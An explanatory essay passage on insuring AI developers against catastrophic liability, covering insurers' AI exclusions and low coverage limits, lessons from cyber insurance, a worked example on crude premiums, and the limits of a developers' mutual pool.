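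Insurers are now removing AI from ordinary policies too. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. One exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove cover for the claim. Some insurers may not use the exclusions they have permission for. AIG has said that it has no current plans to do so.

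Specialist insurers sell cover designed for AI, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay at most 3% of a $10 billion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

The limits are low partly because insurers have little idea what a typical AI claim costs. CSIS contrasts that $1.5 billion with the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over a chatbot's false answer. It also cites the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry think tank, which judges that generative AI fails several standard tests of insurability. These include that the maximum loss be manageable and that insurers have enough information about the customer.

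IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions for ordinary business losses by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing.

A mutual would not depend on insurers being willing to sell insurance. Anthropic's cash alone is more than six times the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial cover. The difficulty is persuading a company with that much money to risk paying for its competitors' losses.

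### Does cyber insurance show that AI cover will fail?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to price or reduce many AI risks, because they had the same trouble with cyberattacks for over twenty years. Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks and often kept them secret. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

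Insurers also had trouble judging how well a company protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires that often failed to show whether a safeguard was set up properly. They based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Their claims records did not always show which safeguards had been in place, so they often lacked good evidence about what to require. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as hard for AI, where there is less agreement about what makes a system safe.

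A compulsory pool with one insurer would avoid part of the problem. Many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires rather than more accurate methods because a more intrusive assessment might have driven customers to a competitor. A single insurer would have no competitors, and it could study five companies much more closely than a cyber insurer studies thousands. But it would still lack a record of catastrophes, and it might not know which precautions prevent them.

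Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be very hard, but says insurers have other tools. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. Trout's earlier point that crude premiums can limit the scale of a dangerous activity also applies.

An example shows when this helps. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $35 million a year by releasing its model more widely, which adds $25 million a year to expected harm if the developer is careful and $75 million if it is careless. The careful developer's wider release earns $10 million a year more than the expected harm, but the careless developer's does $40 million more expected harm than it earns. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges either one an extra $50 million a year.

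If each developer has only $4 billion and no insurance, it can pay only 40% of the damages from a $10 billion accident. The expected payment is $10 million a year for the careful developer and $30 million for the careless one, so both go ahead. The $50 million premium stops both. Stopping the careless developer avoids a net loss of $40 million, while stopping the careful one gives up a gain of $10 million, so crude pricing is better than no insurance.

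The result is different when developers can pay in full and judge their own risk correctly. Without insurance, the careful developer goes ahead and the careless one does not, which is the best outcome. The crude premium then stops only the careful developer and wastes $10 million a year.

Trout's argument is therefore strongest for developers that could not pay their damages or that underestimate their risk. Anthropic's new wealth makes inability to pay less of a concern in its case, at least for a $10 billion loss. The argument about underestimated risk could apply to a developer of any size, because even an overconfident company has to pay its premium.

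Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments should focus on requiring companies to report risks and incidents, rather than rely on liability and insurance. A pool would need that information too, so compulsory reporting would be useful whether or not a government also required insurance.

### Which losses can no pool pay for?

A mutual cannot pay out more than its own funds, its reinsurance and what its members can contribute. A disaster that bankrupted several members at once could exhaust it, and only a government could then pay the remaining victims.

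Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. Courts would probably make a developer pay for only a small part of that, and its liability insurance would not pay for the rest. Trout adds that liability law works poorly for harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears only after many years or has no clear cause.

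No pool could compensate people for human extinction. Trout hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.
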